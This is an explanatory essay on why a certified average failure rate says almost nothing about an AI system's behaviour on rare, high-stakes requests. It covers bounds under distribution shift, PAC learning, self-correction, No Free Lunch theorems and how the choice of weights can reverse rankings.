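# What average performance over tasks leaves unproven about rare situations

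## Tasks, weights and what it means to certify a system

Average performance is the usual measure of how well a machine-learning system works. An evaluator gives the system many problems, scores each answer and reports the mean. In classical machine learning, according to *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021), a "good" result is one with "small average test loss". The average works well for comparing systems and tracking progress, but it is less suited to safety, because a system can fail every time on a kind of problem that counts for a tiny share of the average, and the average will hardly move. Researchers in statistics, operations research and AI safety have all studied the consequences, using somewhat different terms.

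A *task* is one kind of situation that a system may face, together with a way of scoring what it does there. Drafting a letter is a task, and so is fixing a bug. The *loss* on a task is a number for how badly the system does on it, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (total failure). If the evaluator only marks answers as passed or failed, the loss is simply the fraction of requests of that kind that the system fails. The *weight* of a task is the share of the average that it counts for, and a *task distribution* is the full assignment of weights to tasks, adding up to one. With k tasks, weights w₁ to wₖ and losses L₁ to Lₖ:

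average loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum with success rates in place of losses. It multiplies a model's reliability in each domain, such as law or coding, by that domain's share of use, and adds up the results.

An evaluation draws its items from a *test distribution*. Once deployed, the system receives inputs from a *deployment distribution*, which software engineers call the operational profile. The two need not match. For example, a benchmark that is half drafting and half coding gives medical questions a weight of zero, however often users ask them.

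Loss can also mislead when a task is hard for anyone. If a user wants a diagnosis from a scan too blurred for any expert to read, even the best possible system may have a loss of 1. *Regret* corrects for this by measuring the gap between what a system achieves on a task and the best achievable there, so it is zero for the blurred scan. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines regret as the shortfall in expected score against an optimal policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) uses a proportional version, in which an agent with a failure rate of δ must reach each goal in a stated set with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. If δ is 0.1 and even a perfect agent would reach some goal only half the time, the agent must reach that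 goal at least 45% of the time.

### A running example

A hypothetical assistant handles a million requests a month. Of these, 70% are drafting, 25% are coding and 4.99% are medical questions. The last 0.01%, or 100 requests, are of one rare, high-stakes kind. An auditor has certified that the average failure rate is at most 0.1%, which allows 1,000 failures a month. The two assistants below would both meet that figure.

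| Kind of request | Weight | Requests a month | Failures, assistant A | Failures, assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 70% | 700,000 | 700 | 630 |
| Coding | 25% | 250,000 | 250 | 225 |
| Medical | 4.99% | 49,900 | 50 | 45 |
| Rare, high-stakes | 0.01% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Assistant B fails all 100 requests where failure matters most. It also has 10% fewer failures than assistant A on everything else (drafting, coding and medicine), so a customer who tried both on everyday work would have reason to prefer it. If B failed only on the rare requests, its average failure rate would be 0.01%, a tenth of the certified figure. The certificate sets no useful limit on failures in the rare requests, because the general rule (divide the average by the weight) gives a ceiling of 1,000%.

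These proportions are realistic. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern healthcare. For comparison with the rare kind, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking.

Those estimates are provisional because even the weight of a rare task is hard to measure. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of messages from people in an emergency and 99% of all other messages. In a million messages with 100 real cases, it would flag 99 of the real cases and about 10,000 others.

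Because such conversations are scarce, OpenAI also runs separate tests on conversations chosen for their difficulty. On one set of more than 1,000, an update to its GPT-5 model raised the share of acceptable responses from 27% to 92%. The company warns that error rates on these hard cases do not represent ordinary traffic. If a task has a weight of 0.01% in an overall average, a gain of 65 percentage points on that task raises the average by 0.0065 percentage points.

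Counting failures also ignores their severity, a problem separate from the weights. A botched cover letter and a botched answer to someone in danger both score 1. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability, which concerns how often a system fails, from safety, which concerns failures with unacceptable consequences. A reliable system can still be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, while a machine that keeps shutting itself down harmlessly is safe but unreliable.

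### Three criteria for the same assistant

The *average-case criterion* measures a system's weighted mean loss or regret. The *worst-case criterion* measures its loss or regret on the worst task in a stated set. The *distributionally robust criterion* measures its average loss or regret under the least favourable task distribution in a stated set of distributions, known as the *ambiguity set*.

The three measures give very different losses for assistant B. Its average loss is 0.1%, and its worst-case loss over the four tasks is 100%. Its distributionally robust loss depends on the chosen ambiguity set. Suppose the set allows the rare kind to grow to anything up to 1% of traffic, with the other tasks keeping their proportions to one another. The least favourable case is the full 1%, where the change in traffic alone raises B's average loss to about 1.09%, nearly eleven times the figure the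 auditor certified.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the third criterion to dissatisfaction with the other two. Optimizing an average assumes that one knows the distribution precisely, which is often unrealistic, while guarding against the single worst case can be too conservative to be practical. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that both are special cases of the third, since an ambiguity set with only one distribution gives the average and a set of all possible distributions gives the worst case. Many choices lie between these two extremes, including conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction of cases.

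### What a certificate covers

To *certify* a system is to establish a bound on its behaviour that holds under stated assumptions and, if the bound rests on samples, at a stated confidence. A measurement alone is weaker. If an assistant fails one of 1,000 independent test requests, its measured failure rate is 0.1%, but an auditor could certify at 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.47%. Here, 95% confidence means that over many such audits, the auditor's method would produce a false bound at most one time in twenty.

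*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the user picks a performance threshold and gets a lower bound, with 99% confidence, on the share of new tasks that will meet it. In the simplest illustration, an agent must take five steps along a row of cells and slips at each step with probability p, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵. Each value of p is a separate task. The researchers drew 250 values of p, ran the agent 1,000 times on each, and obtained bounds close to the true values, which they could compute exactly because the example is so small.

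The guarantee is sound, but it assumes that new tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution as the sampled ones, and it covers only a share of them. If the certified share is 99%, the system may perform arbitrarily badly on the remaining 1%. A kind of request with a weight of 0.01% is a hundredth the size of that remainder, so the system could fail on every such request without violating the guarantee.

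The auditor in the running example needs similar assumptions. The test requests must come from the same mix as the real traffic, and one outcome must not affect the next. The second condition is plausible when each request opens a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to such sessions, because outcomes are not independent when an agent carries memory from one job to the next. Someone must also decide what counts as a failure, since a language model has no full specification that defines it.

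Such certificates can serve as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

### Rare, unseen and impossible

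People who argue about safety often switch between saying that a failure is rare, that nobody has seen it, and that it cannot happen, even though each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

A *rare* failure has a low probability under some distribution, but it can still happen regularly. If a system handles a million requests a month, a failure with a probability of one in 100,000 per request will occur about ten times a month.

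A failure is *unseen* if it has not appeared in any test so far. A test of 1,000 requests would miss that same one-in-100,000 failure 99 times out of 100, and the tester would have a *clean result*, meaning a test run in which no failure appeared. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, so failures can first appear after release even when the test distribution matches the deployment distribution perfectly. A common failure can also go unseen if the tests were few or of the wrong kind.

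Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled replies to a single prompt from a single model at two settings of "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each word is. They found no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The result at 0.7 gave a lower bound of zero on the probability of harm, which fits a model that never produces a harmful reply to that prompt and one that seldom does equally well.

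The claim that a failure *cannot happen* covers every case, including those nobody has tried. Testing can't establish this for a language model by checking every output, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Nazeri and colleagues note that because the model picks its tokens at random, the probability of a harmful reply is rarely exactly zero, however small training has made it. Claims of impossibility usually need some other basis. For example, an assistant with no connection to a payment system cannot make a payment, however badly it behaves, but this argument holds only if there really is no connection.

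### Three senses of "rare"

The word "rare" has a further ambiguity, because it can describe a task, a failure or an event in the world.

A *rare task* is one with a very small weight, like the 100 high-stakes requests in the running example. Rarity is relative to a distribution, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues are mainly interested in situations that make up almost none of a system's training and almost all of its deployment. An evaluator who knows that a rare task exists can write examples of it and test the system on them, without waiting for them to appear in traffic.

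A failure can also be rare on ordinary tasks. Suppose the assistant handles coding requests well but wrongly deletes a file once in every 50,000. With 250,000 coding requests a month, this happens about five times. Jones and colleagues study a version of this for single queries and find that many have a small but non-zero probability of producing an unwanted output. Testing a wider range of unusual requests may do little to expose such a failure. The tester has to repeat ordinary requests many times or find a way to estimate the small probability. The average alone does not distinguish this case from failure on a rare task, because 100 failures among 250,000 coding requests add exactly as much to it as 100 failures in 100 high-stakes requests.

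Finally, an event in the environment may be rare. Richens and colleagues describe an environment by its transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They prove that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of these transitions, but an imperfect agent, or one that handles only goals of limited length, may not have needed to learn the improbable ones. Suppose a user asks the assistant to run a nightly backup, and once in a million runs the disk fills up halfway through. The request is ordinary, so a list of unusual requests would not reveal this event, and someone has to think of the full disk and simulate it.

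## What a bound on the average implies about a single rare task

The auditor's certificate in the running example limits the average failure rate to 0.1%, yet it allows the assistant to fail every one of its rare, high-stakes requests. A short inequality explains why. Let e be the certified ceiling on the average loss, and let one task have weight p and loss L. The average is that task's contribution, p × L, plus the contributions of all the other tasks. No loss is negative, so the other tasks cannot bring the sum down, and p × L alone can be at most e. Dividing by p gives:

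L ≤ e/p

For the assistant, with e at 0.1%, the ceilings are as follows.

| Kind of request | Weight (p) | Ceiling on its failure rate (e/p) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 70% | 0.14% |
| Coding | 25% | 0.4% |
| Medical | 4.99% | 2.0% |
| Rare, high-stakes | 0.01% | 1,000% |

A good average therefore gives a guarantee for common tasks. The failure rate for someone who only drafts letters can be at most slightly above the average, and the rate for someone with medical questions can be at most twenty times the average. For the rare requests, and for any other task whose weight is at or below e, the bound is *vacuous*, meaning true but ruling nothing out. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% on the rare requests, the auditor would have to certify an average of 0.001%, or ten failures in a million requests instead of 1,000.

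The bound is also tight, so no argument from the same two numbers can improve on it. If p is larger than e, a system with a loss of e/p on the task and no loss anywhere else has an average loss of exactly e. If p is smaller than e, a system can fail the task every time and add less than e to its average loss, as assistant B does.

Additional information can lower the upper bound on the rare failure rate. If the auditor knew that at least 950 of the 1,000 permitted failures fell on ordinary requests, at most 50 could fall on the 100 rare ones, which would cap their failure rate at 50%. But this requires knowing both the total number of failures and the number on ordinary requests to within a few dozen per million, before any allowance for sampling error. Testing the rare requests directly would usually be easier.

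### Many rare tasks at once

By the same reasoning, a group of tasks whose weights add up to P has an average loss of at most e/P. Suppose the assistant handled 1,000 rare kinds of request, each with a weight of 0.01%, together making up 10% of its traffic. The average failure rate across the group could be at most 1%, so at most ten of the 1,000 kinds could fail every time.

That is useful to someone who picks a rare kind at random, since the chance of picking one of the ten is at most 1%, but not to someone worried about a particular kind, which may be one of the ten. Most safety questions are about a particular kind. An evaluator who asks about people in an emergency cannot get the answer from good results on 990 other rare kinds.

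The inequality also implies that tasks with a loss of at least t have a total weight of at most e/t. Requests of kinds that fail at least half the time therefore make up no more than 0.2% of the assistant's traffic, but the certificate doesn't show which kinds, if any, those are.

An average would apply to a particular rare task if failures were randomly distributed across tasks. *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers* (2025) studies a model of this kind, in which a fixed fraction of a function's answers is wrong and chance alone decides which ones, so every input is equally likely to get a wrong answer. But the average gives no reason to believe that failures are random, as the matching averages of assistants A and B show.

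### Harm without an upper limit

So far the loss has run from 0 to 1, which limits how much a rare task can add to the average. Harm measured in money or injuries has no such cap. Suppose an ordinary failure costs $10 and a failure on a rare request costs $10 million. Assistant A's 1,000 failures cost $10,000 a month, while Assistant B's 1,000 failures cost just over $1 billion.

The inequality also applies when the auditor certifies the average harm instead of the average failure rate. If the average is at most one cent per request, the harm per rare request can average at most $100 (one cent divided by 0.0001), a limit that grows without bound as p shrinks. A $10 million failure could then occur in at most one rare request in 100,000. This is a much stronger guarantee than a failure rate of 0.1%, but it is also much harder to establish, because a sample that misses the $10 million failures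 will make the average look tiny.

The measure must also count only harm. If it subtracts benefits, the derivation fails because other tasks can lower the sum. A benefit of one dollar per letter across 700,000 letters would offset $700,000 of harm elsewhere.

### When deployment differs from the test

The inequality assumes that the average and the weight come from the same distribution. In practice an evaluator measures the average under the test distribution and wants to know about the deployment distribution. The link between them is the *density ratio* of each task, its deployment weight divided by its test weight. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the standard identity: the deployment loss equals the average, under the test distribution, of the density ratio times the loss. If no ratio exceeds k, then:

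deployment loss ≤ k × test loss

The earlier bound is a special case of this one. If a crisis line sent the assistant only the rare requests, its deployment distribution would put all its weight on one task. The ratio would then be 1/p, or 10,000, and the bound would again be e/p.

Smaller shifts give more useful bounds. If the rare requests grow to 1% of traffic, as in the earlier example, k is 100 and the deployment loss is at most 10%. The true limit is lower because the loss on any task cannot exceed 1. In the worst case, a system fails all the rare requests, which uses up 100 of its 1,000 permitted failures per million, and spreads the other 900 over ordinary requests. Assistant B does this, and its loss after the shift is about 1.09%, which is therefore the highest possible for any system that meets the certificate. The limit is exactly k times e only when the tasks with the highest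 ratio have a test weight of at least e.

An auditor often has to estimate the ratios. For a loss between 0 and 1, the 2026 paper shows that the resulting estimate of deployment loss is off by at most the average error in the ratios under the test distribution. If an auditor assumed that the traffic had not changed when the rare requests had grown to 1%, the average ratio error would be about 0.02. The estimate could then be off by up to two percentage points, twenty times the certified average.

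If deployment includes tasks that the test leaves out, there is no such k and no bound. For example, two assistants could respond identically to every drafting and coding request, the two kinds that each make up half of the earlier benchmark, while the first is always right on medical questions and the second is always wrong. No amount of testing on that benchmark could tell them apart. In a hospital where half of the requests are medical, the second would fail at least half the time, while the first might almost never fail.

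A system that can decline to answer can avoid part of this problem. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) calculates how much refusing helps when a system must answer at least a given share of requests and keep its error rate on those answers below a given limit. Suppose it must answer 80% of requests with at most 1% of the answers wrong, makes no errors on familiar requests and can recognise unfamiliar ones. An auditor can then certify it only if unfamiliar requests make up no more than 20.8% of deployment traffic, because it can refuse 20% of all requests and answer another 0.8% wrongly without exceeding the error limit. Above 20.8%, more test data of the same kind would not make certification possible.

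In an intermediate case, the test covers everything but some ratios are enormous. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) finds that whether good performance transfers then depends crucially on the tail of the ratio, meaning how often very large values occur. To see why for losses between 0 and 1, one can pick any k, apply the factor-k bound to the tasks whose ratio is at most k, and assume total failure on the rest. With a test loss of 0.1%, a k of 5 and 1% of deployment traffic above that ratio, the deployment loss is at most 0.5% plus 1%, or 1.5%.

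Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three minimum requirements for inferring deployment behaviour from tests. Two of them are that the test inputs match the deployment inputs and that the sample is large enough. A large sample cannot make up for a mismatch, as the example of the two assistants in the hospital shows.

### What PAC learning guarantees

Leslie Valiant introduced *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning in 1984. A learner receives random examples from some distribution and must, with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), produce a rule whose error rate is at most ε ("approximately correct"). Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Randomized Reductions* that a PAC learner must succeed under any distribution of inputs, which is why the guarantee is called "distribution-free".

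The error rate is defined over the same distribution that supplied the training examples. The guarantee is that, for every distribution, a learner trained on examples from that distribution will probably do well on it. A worst-case guarantee would require a single rule, already trained, to do well on every distribution.

In the simplest PAC result, a learner chooses among about a million candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. A rule with an error rate above ε fits m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that any such rule fits them all is at most a million times that. About 18,500 examples are enough to keep the chance of picking a rule with an error rate above 0.1% to at most 1%, whatever distribution the examples come from.

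If the 18,500 examples come from the assistant's traffic, they will include fewer than two rare requests on average, and none about 16% of the time. When there are none, a rule that is wrong on every rare request and right everywhere else fits the examples as well as the perfect rule. The learner may pick it, and the PAC guarantee still holds because the rule's error rate is only 0.01%.

The learner can extend the guarantee to the rare requests in two ways. It can use a much smaller ε, but guaranteeing a failure rate below 10% on these requests requires an ε of 0.001% and about 1.85 million examples. Or it can train on a distribution in which these requests are common, but someone must first know about them and collect examples.

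### Problems where the average is enough

The e/p bound is tight when nothing else is known about a system or its task. For some mathematical problems, though, the right answers are so closely related that a program with good average performance can be turned into a procedure that works on every input.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed the best-known method, called *self-correction*, and Richard Lipton proposed the idea independently. Take a function that is linear modulo a prime q, such as f(x) = 7x mod 101. "Mod 101" means keeping the remainder after division by 101, so every input and output is a whole number from 0 to 100. A program P is supposed to compute f, and it gives the right answer on at least 99% of inputs. Nobody knows where its errors are. To find f(x) for a particular x, the procedure does the following:

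1. Pick r at random from 0 to q − 1, each value being equally likely.
2. Run P on x + r and on r, with the addition modulo q.
3. Return P(x + r) − P(r), also modulo q.

If both runs are right, the answer is right, because linearity gives f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). The number r is equally likely to be any input, so P gets it wrong with probability at most 1%. The same is true of x + r, because adding a fixed number to a uniformly random one, modulo q, gives another uniformly random number. The chance that at least one run is wrong is therefore at most 2%, so the procedure is right with probability at least 98% on every x.

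Suppose P is right everywhere except at 3, where it returns 50 instead of 21. To find f(3), the procedure might draw r = 40. It then computes P(43) − P(40) = 99 − 78 = 21, which is correct. It goes wrong only if r is 0 or 3, two of the 101 possible values, because those are the only draws that make it run P on 3. Running P on 3 directly would give the wrong answer every time.

Repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors rarer still. The chance of a wrong majority is at most about 0.12% with three repetitions and below 0.01% with five. The program has to be fairly accurate to begin with. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, starts from a program that is right 80% of the time, so two runs are both right at least 60% of the time and the majority converges on the correct answer. At 75% accuracy, a single attempt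 is guaranteed to be right only 50% of the time, and repetition may not help. *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (2026) describes methods that work at lower accuracy, though they may need extra information because the program's answers can then be consistent with several functions.

This is consistent with the e/p bound, which concerns P itself, and P still fails on 3. The procedure succeeds because it never depends on P at any particular input. Whatever x is, each number the procedure passes to P has the same uniform distribution on which P's 99% was measured, so the density ratio described earlier is 1 for each run. The argument would fail if P's 99% had been measured only on small numbers.

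The broader property is *random self-reducibility*, which means that one can work out the answer for any input from the answers for random inputs. Lipton showed that polynomials of low degree over a finite field have this property, and the permanent is an example. To compute the permanent of an n × n table of numbers, one picks an entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplies the entries together, and adds up the products for every possible choice. Doing this quickly for large tables is extremely hard. For a table X and a random table R, the permanent of X + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so its values at n + 1 points determine it, just as two points determine a straight line. The procedure uses a program to compute the permanents at t = 1, 2, …, n + 1, fits the polynomial, and evaluates it at t = 0 to get the permanent of X. Each table given to the program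 is uniformly random.

Each extra run adds another chance of error. A 10 × 10 table takes 11 runs, so a program that is right 99% of the time gives the right answer with a probability of at least 89%. A 100 × 100 table takes 101 runs, and the error chances add up to more than 100%, so this calculation no longer guarantees anything. Better decoding solves this problem. *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019) relies on a lemma under which accuracy on just over two thirds of random inputs is enough, as long as the field is more than twelve times as large as the degree.

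Miklós Ajtai found a connection of this kind in 1996 for lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. He showed that an algorithm that is good on average at finding the shortest vector in a certain kind of random lattice would yield one that finds approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. Cryptographers use this result to argue that if the approximate problem is hard for even some lattices, breaking a randomly generated code must be hard too.

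### Why this rarely helps with everyday tasks

Self-correction requires an exact relation between the answer to one question and the answers to random others. Those random questions must follow the distribution on which the program proved accurate, and the set of questions the program gets wrong must not change while the procedure runs. Some tasks that people give an AI assistant meet the first requirement. For example, one can split a multiplication into four products of random-looking numbers, and Warmbrand lists matrix multiplication and modular exponentiation among the other functions that qualify.

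Most requests lack the structure that would let a system recover the right answer from its answers to random other requests. If someone describes a medical emergency, there is no random value to add to the message, and no way to get the right advice by subtracting the answers to two unrelated messages. Erata and colleagues built a system that searches for such relations automatically. The basic version found them for 43 of 80 mathematical functions, including the first known one for the sigmoid curve used in neural networks, and a version that uses language models found them for 64. These results suggest that such relations are more common in mathematics than the hand-derived examples indicated, but they give no reason to expect them in advice or drafting.

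Even with linear structure, some kinds of high average score don't help recover the hard outputs. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (2022) considers functions with many outputs and measures the share of outputs that are correct. If nearly all of the correct outputs are zero, a circuit that always outputs zeros scores high but provides no useful information for recovering the few hard outputs.

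There is also a theoretical limit on self-correction for *NP-complete* problems, the hardest problems in the class NP. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. One NP-complete problem is SAT, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2005), Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that no NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive self-corrector unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses to its third level. *Non-adaptive* means that the procedure chooses all its questions before seeing any answers, as both procedures above do. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, and most complexity theorists expect it not to collapse. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow had reached the same conclusion in 1993 for a narrower class of procedures.

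The theorem does not cover adaptive procedures such as Ajtai's reduction. But the approximate lattice problem that Ajtai's reduction applies to is probably not NP-complete, so the reduction does not show a way around the limit. A newer approach by Ilango and Lombardi uses obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does, to derive average-case hardness from worst-case assumptions that go beyond the usual assumption that P differs from NP.

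All of these methods need randomness. The survey *Average-Case Complexity*, also by Bogdanov and Trevisan, explains that if a procedure always gives the program the same queries for a given input, the program's few errors could fall on exactly those queries. Such a procedure could be reliable only if it could solve the problem without the program.

Complexity theory changed a good deal in 2026, so it matters which of these results depend on unproved assumptions. The two self-correction procedures depend on none. The Bogdanov–Trevisan theorem is proved, but the limit it sets depends on the hierarchy not collapsing, which is believed but unproved. If P equalled NP, the hierarchy would collapse entirely and the limit would disappear. Whether P equals NP remains open, as Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026).

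The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. It held that solving 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes exponential time, but in October OpenAI published a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general, and its running time is still far from the polynomial time that would make P equal NP. The refutation therefore leaves the Bogdanov–Trevisan limit in place, but it does affect some claims that a problem is hard on average. For example, the hypothesis had implied that finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network is hard in the worst case. A reduction can carry worst-case hardness over to random inputs, but the hypothesis can no longer be used to show that this problem is hard in the worst case. The problem may still be hard, since a conclusion derived from a false assumption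 can be true.

### Similar tasks as a weaker bridge

Everyday tasks resemble one another, even though they may lack exact relations. If an assistant handles thousands of common medical questions well, it seems reasonable to expect it to handle an unusual but very similar question well too. This expectation assumes that the loss changes only a little between similar tasks, a property mathematicians call *smoothness*.

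A vacuous bound on the loss for rare requests can become useful if the loss is smooth, meaning that similar requests have similar losses. Suppose the rare requests closely resemble a group of medical questions that make up 1% of traffic. If the average loss over all traffic is certified to be at most 0.1%, the group's average loss is at most 10%. If the loss on a rare request also differs by at most five percentage points from the loss on any question in the group, the loss on the rare requests is at most 15%. The bound from the average alone is 1,000%.

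The five points are hard to justify. Kaur cites research showing that the safe behaviour of language models can fail to carry over between prompts that have the same meaning but a different structure. Such prompts are almost no distance apart by any measure based on meaning, yet the loss can jump from one to the other.

The loss can also jump when the system's behaviour stays the same. Changing "adult" to "child" in a question about the dose of a medicine barely alters the wording, and an assistant might give the same reply to both versions. But the right answer changes, so that reply may be correct in one case and dangerous in the other.

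Smoothness is more plausible for some rare tasks than for others. A request that combines two familiar subjects in an unfamiliar way, such as a cover letter for a beekeeper, probably calls for nothing that the assistant has not done many times before. Smoothness is less plausible when a request is rare because something has gone wrong, since the usual response may be the wrong one. Testers can look for jumps in score by changing one detail of a request at a time and scoring both versions. A large jump shows where the assumption fails, but finding none among common requests does not test the step from a common request to a rare one.

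## How the choice of weights decides what a score can show

The bounds so far take the weights as given, but someone has to choose them. Even a plain mean over benchmark questions depends on a choice of weights. If 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are about coding, coding has a weight of 30%, whether or not the question writers considered this. An evaluator can weight tasks by how often users bring them, weight all tasks equally, give simple tasks more weight than complex ones, or weight each task by the harm a failure would cause. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems.

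### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a company is choosing between two systems, C and D. C fails 0.1% of common requests and 50% of one rare kind. D fails 0.2% of common requests and never fails on the rare kind. As in the running example, the rare kind makes up 0.01% of traffic, or 100 requests in a million. Out of a million requests, C fails about 1,050 and D about 2,000.

| Weighting | Weight of the rare kind | Average loss, C | Average loss, D | Better system |
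|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | 0.01% | 0.105% | 0.200% | C |
| Equal weight for each kind | 50% | 25.05% | 0.10% | D |
| Severity, if a rare failure costs 10,000 times as much | about 50% | 25.05% | 0.10% | D |

The evaluator gets the severity weights by multiplying each kind's frequency by the severity of a failure, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Here a severity of 10,000 cancels a frequency of one in 10,000, so the last two rows match.

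The two systems tie when the rare kind has a weight of one in 501, or about 0.2%. That is about 20 times its share of traffic, so D is the better choice if a rare failure is more than about 20 times as bad as a common one. A company that cannot decide whether a rare failure is 1,000 or 100,000 times as bad can still choose D, because D is better in both cases.

Under equal weighting, the result can change with how the evaluator divides requests into kinds, even if the systems stay the same. The table treats all common requests as one kind. If the evaluator split them into 500 kinds and left the rare requests as one kind, C and D would tie. If the evaluator split the common requests any further, C would again score higher.

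Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. If D failed only 0.1% of common requests, it would match C there and beat it on the rare kind, so every weighting that gave the rare kind any weight would favour D. Decision theorists would say that D *dominates* C. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus that a decision maker should discard dominated options. They see reasonable ways to choose among the rest, but no single best one.

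### Equal weight for every possible problem

One way to avoid favouring any task would be to include every possible problem and weight them all equally. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied this case for search algorithms, which look for a good option by trying one after another. Each problem assigns a cost to every option, and there are finitely many options and possible costs. They proved that, with all such problems weighted equally, any two algorithms perform equally well on average after the same number of distinct tries. This holds for any performance measure based on the costs found, even when one algorithm searches at random.

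An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box may or may not hold a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens boxes 1 and 2, another opens boxes 1 and 3, and each finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. A searcher who looks in box 1 before choosing the second box does no better, because whatever is in box 1, box 2 holds a prize in half of the remaining arrangements, and so does box 3.

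If boxes 1 and 2 always have the same contents, four arrangements remain. The first searcher finds a prize in two of them and the second in three, because box 2 never holds a prize when box 1 is empty. In the other four arrangements, where boxes 1 and 2 differ, the first searcher always finds a prize and the second finds one in three, so the two searchers do equally well over all eight.

Some methods can still be better than others in practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that the theorems use uniform weights only as a tool for analysis, not as a recommendation. The main lesson is that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it is used on. For example, decades of work on finding short routes between cities have presumably produced algorithms that suit the kinds of map people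 care about.

Igel and Toussaint write in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the equality holds for a set of equally likely problems only when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the costs among the options always gives another problem in the set. The four arrangements with matching boxes don't meet this condition, because moving the prizes from boxes 1 and 2 to boxes 1 and 3 gives an arrangement outside the set. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

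But unequal weights do not always give searchers different average scores. If each box had a 10% chance of holding a prize, independently of the others, every searcher would find a prize within two tries 19% of the time. Knowing that some structure exists is not enough either. A searcher who knows that two of the boxes match, but not which two, still has no reason to prefer one pair of boxes to another.

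Similar theorems apply to learning from data. In *cross-validation*, a developer compares several learning methods on data held back from training and picks the one with the best score. Wolpert considers a second developer who picks the one with the worst score. The second developer does just as well on inputs outside the training data, averaged over all possible relations between inputs and answers. The near-universal preference for the best score therefore reflects an assumption about which relations are likely. Wolpert notes that nobody disputes this assumption, but that it is very hard to express mathematically.

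Two algorithms with the same average performance can also differ in their worst cases. Wolpert and Macready point out that one might beat the other by a wide margin on a few problems but never lose by a wide margin, if the other wins narrowly on many more.

### Weighting by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a single score for the intelligence of any agent, whether human or machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game of chess. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program can describe, as long as its total reward cannot exceed 1. There are infinitely many of these, so equal weights are impossible. Instead, each extra bit in the shortest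 program that describes an environment halves its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ is the score of agent π, V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. The sum runs over all environments.

The weights fall very quickly as environments take longer to describe. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another, which is less than three typed characters, has about a millionth of its weight. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment and not among the simplest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, since that program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

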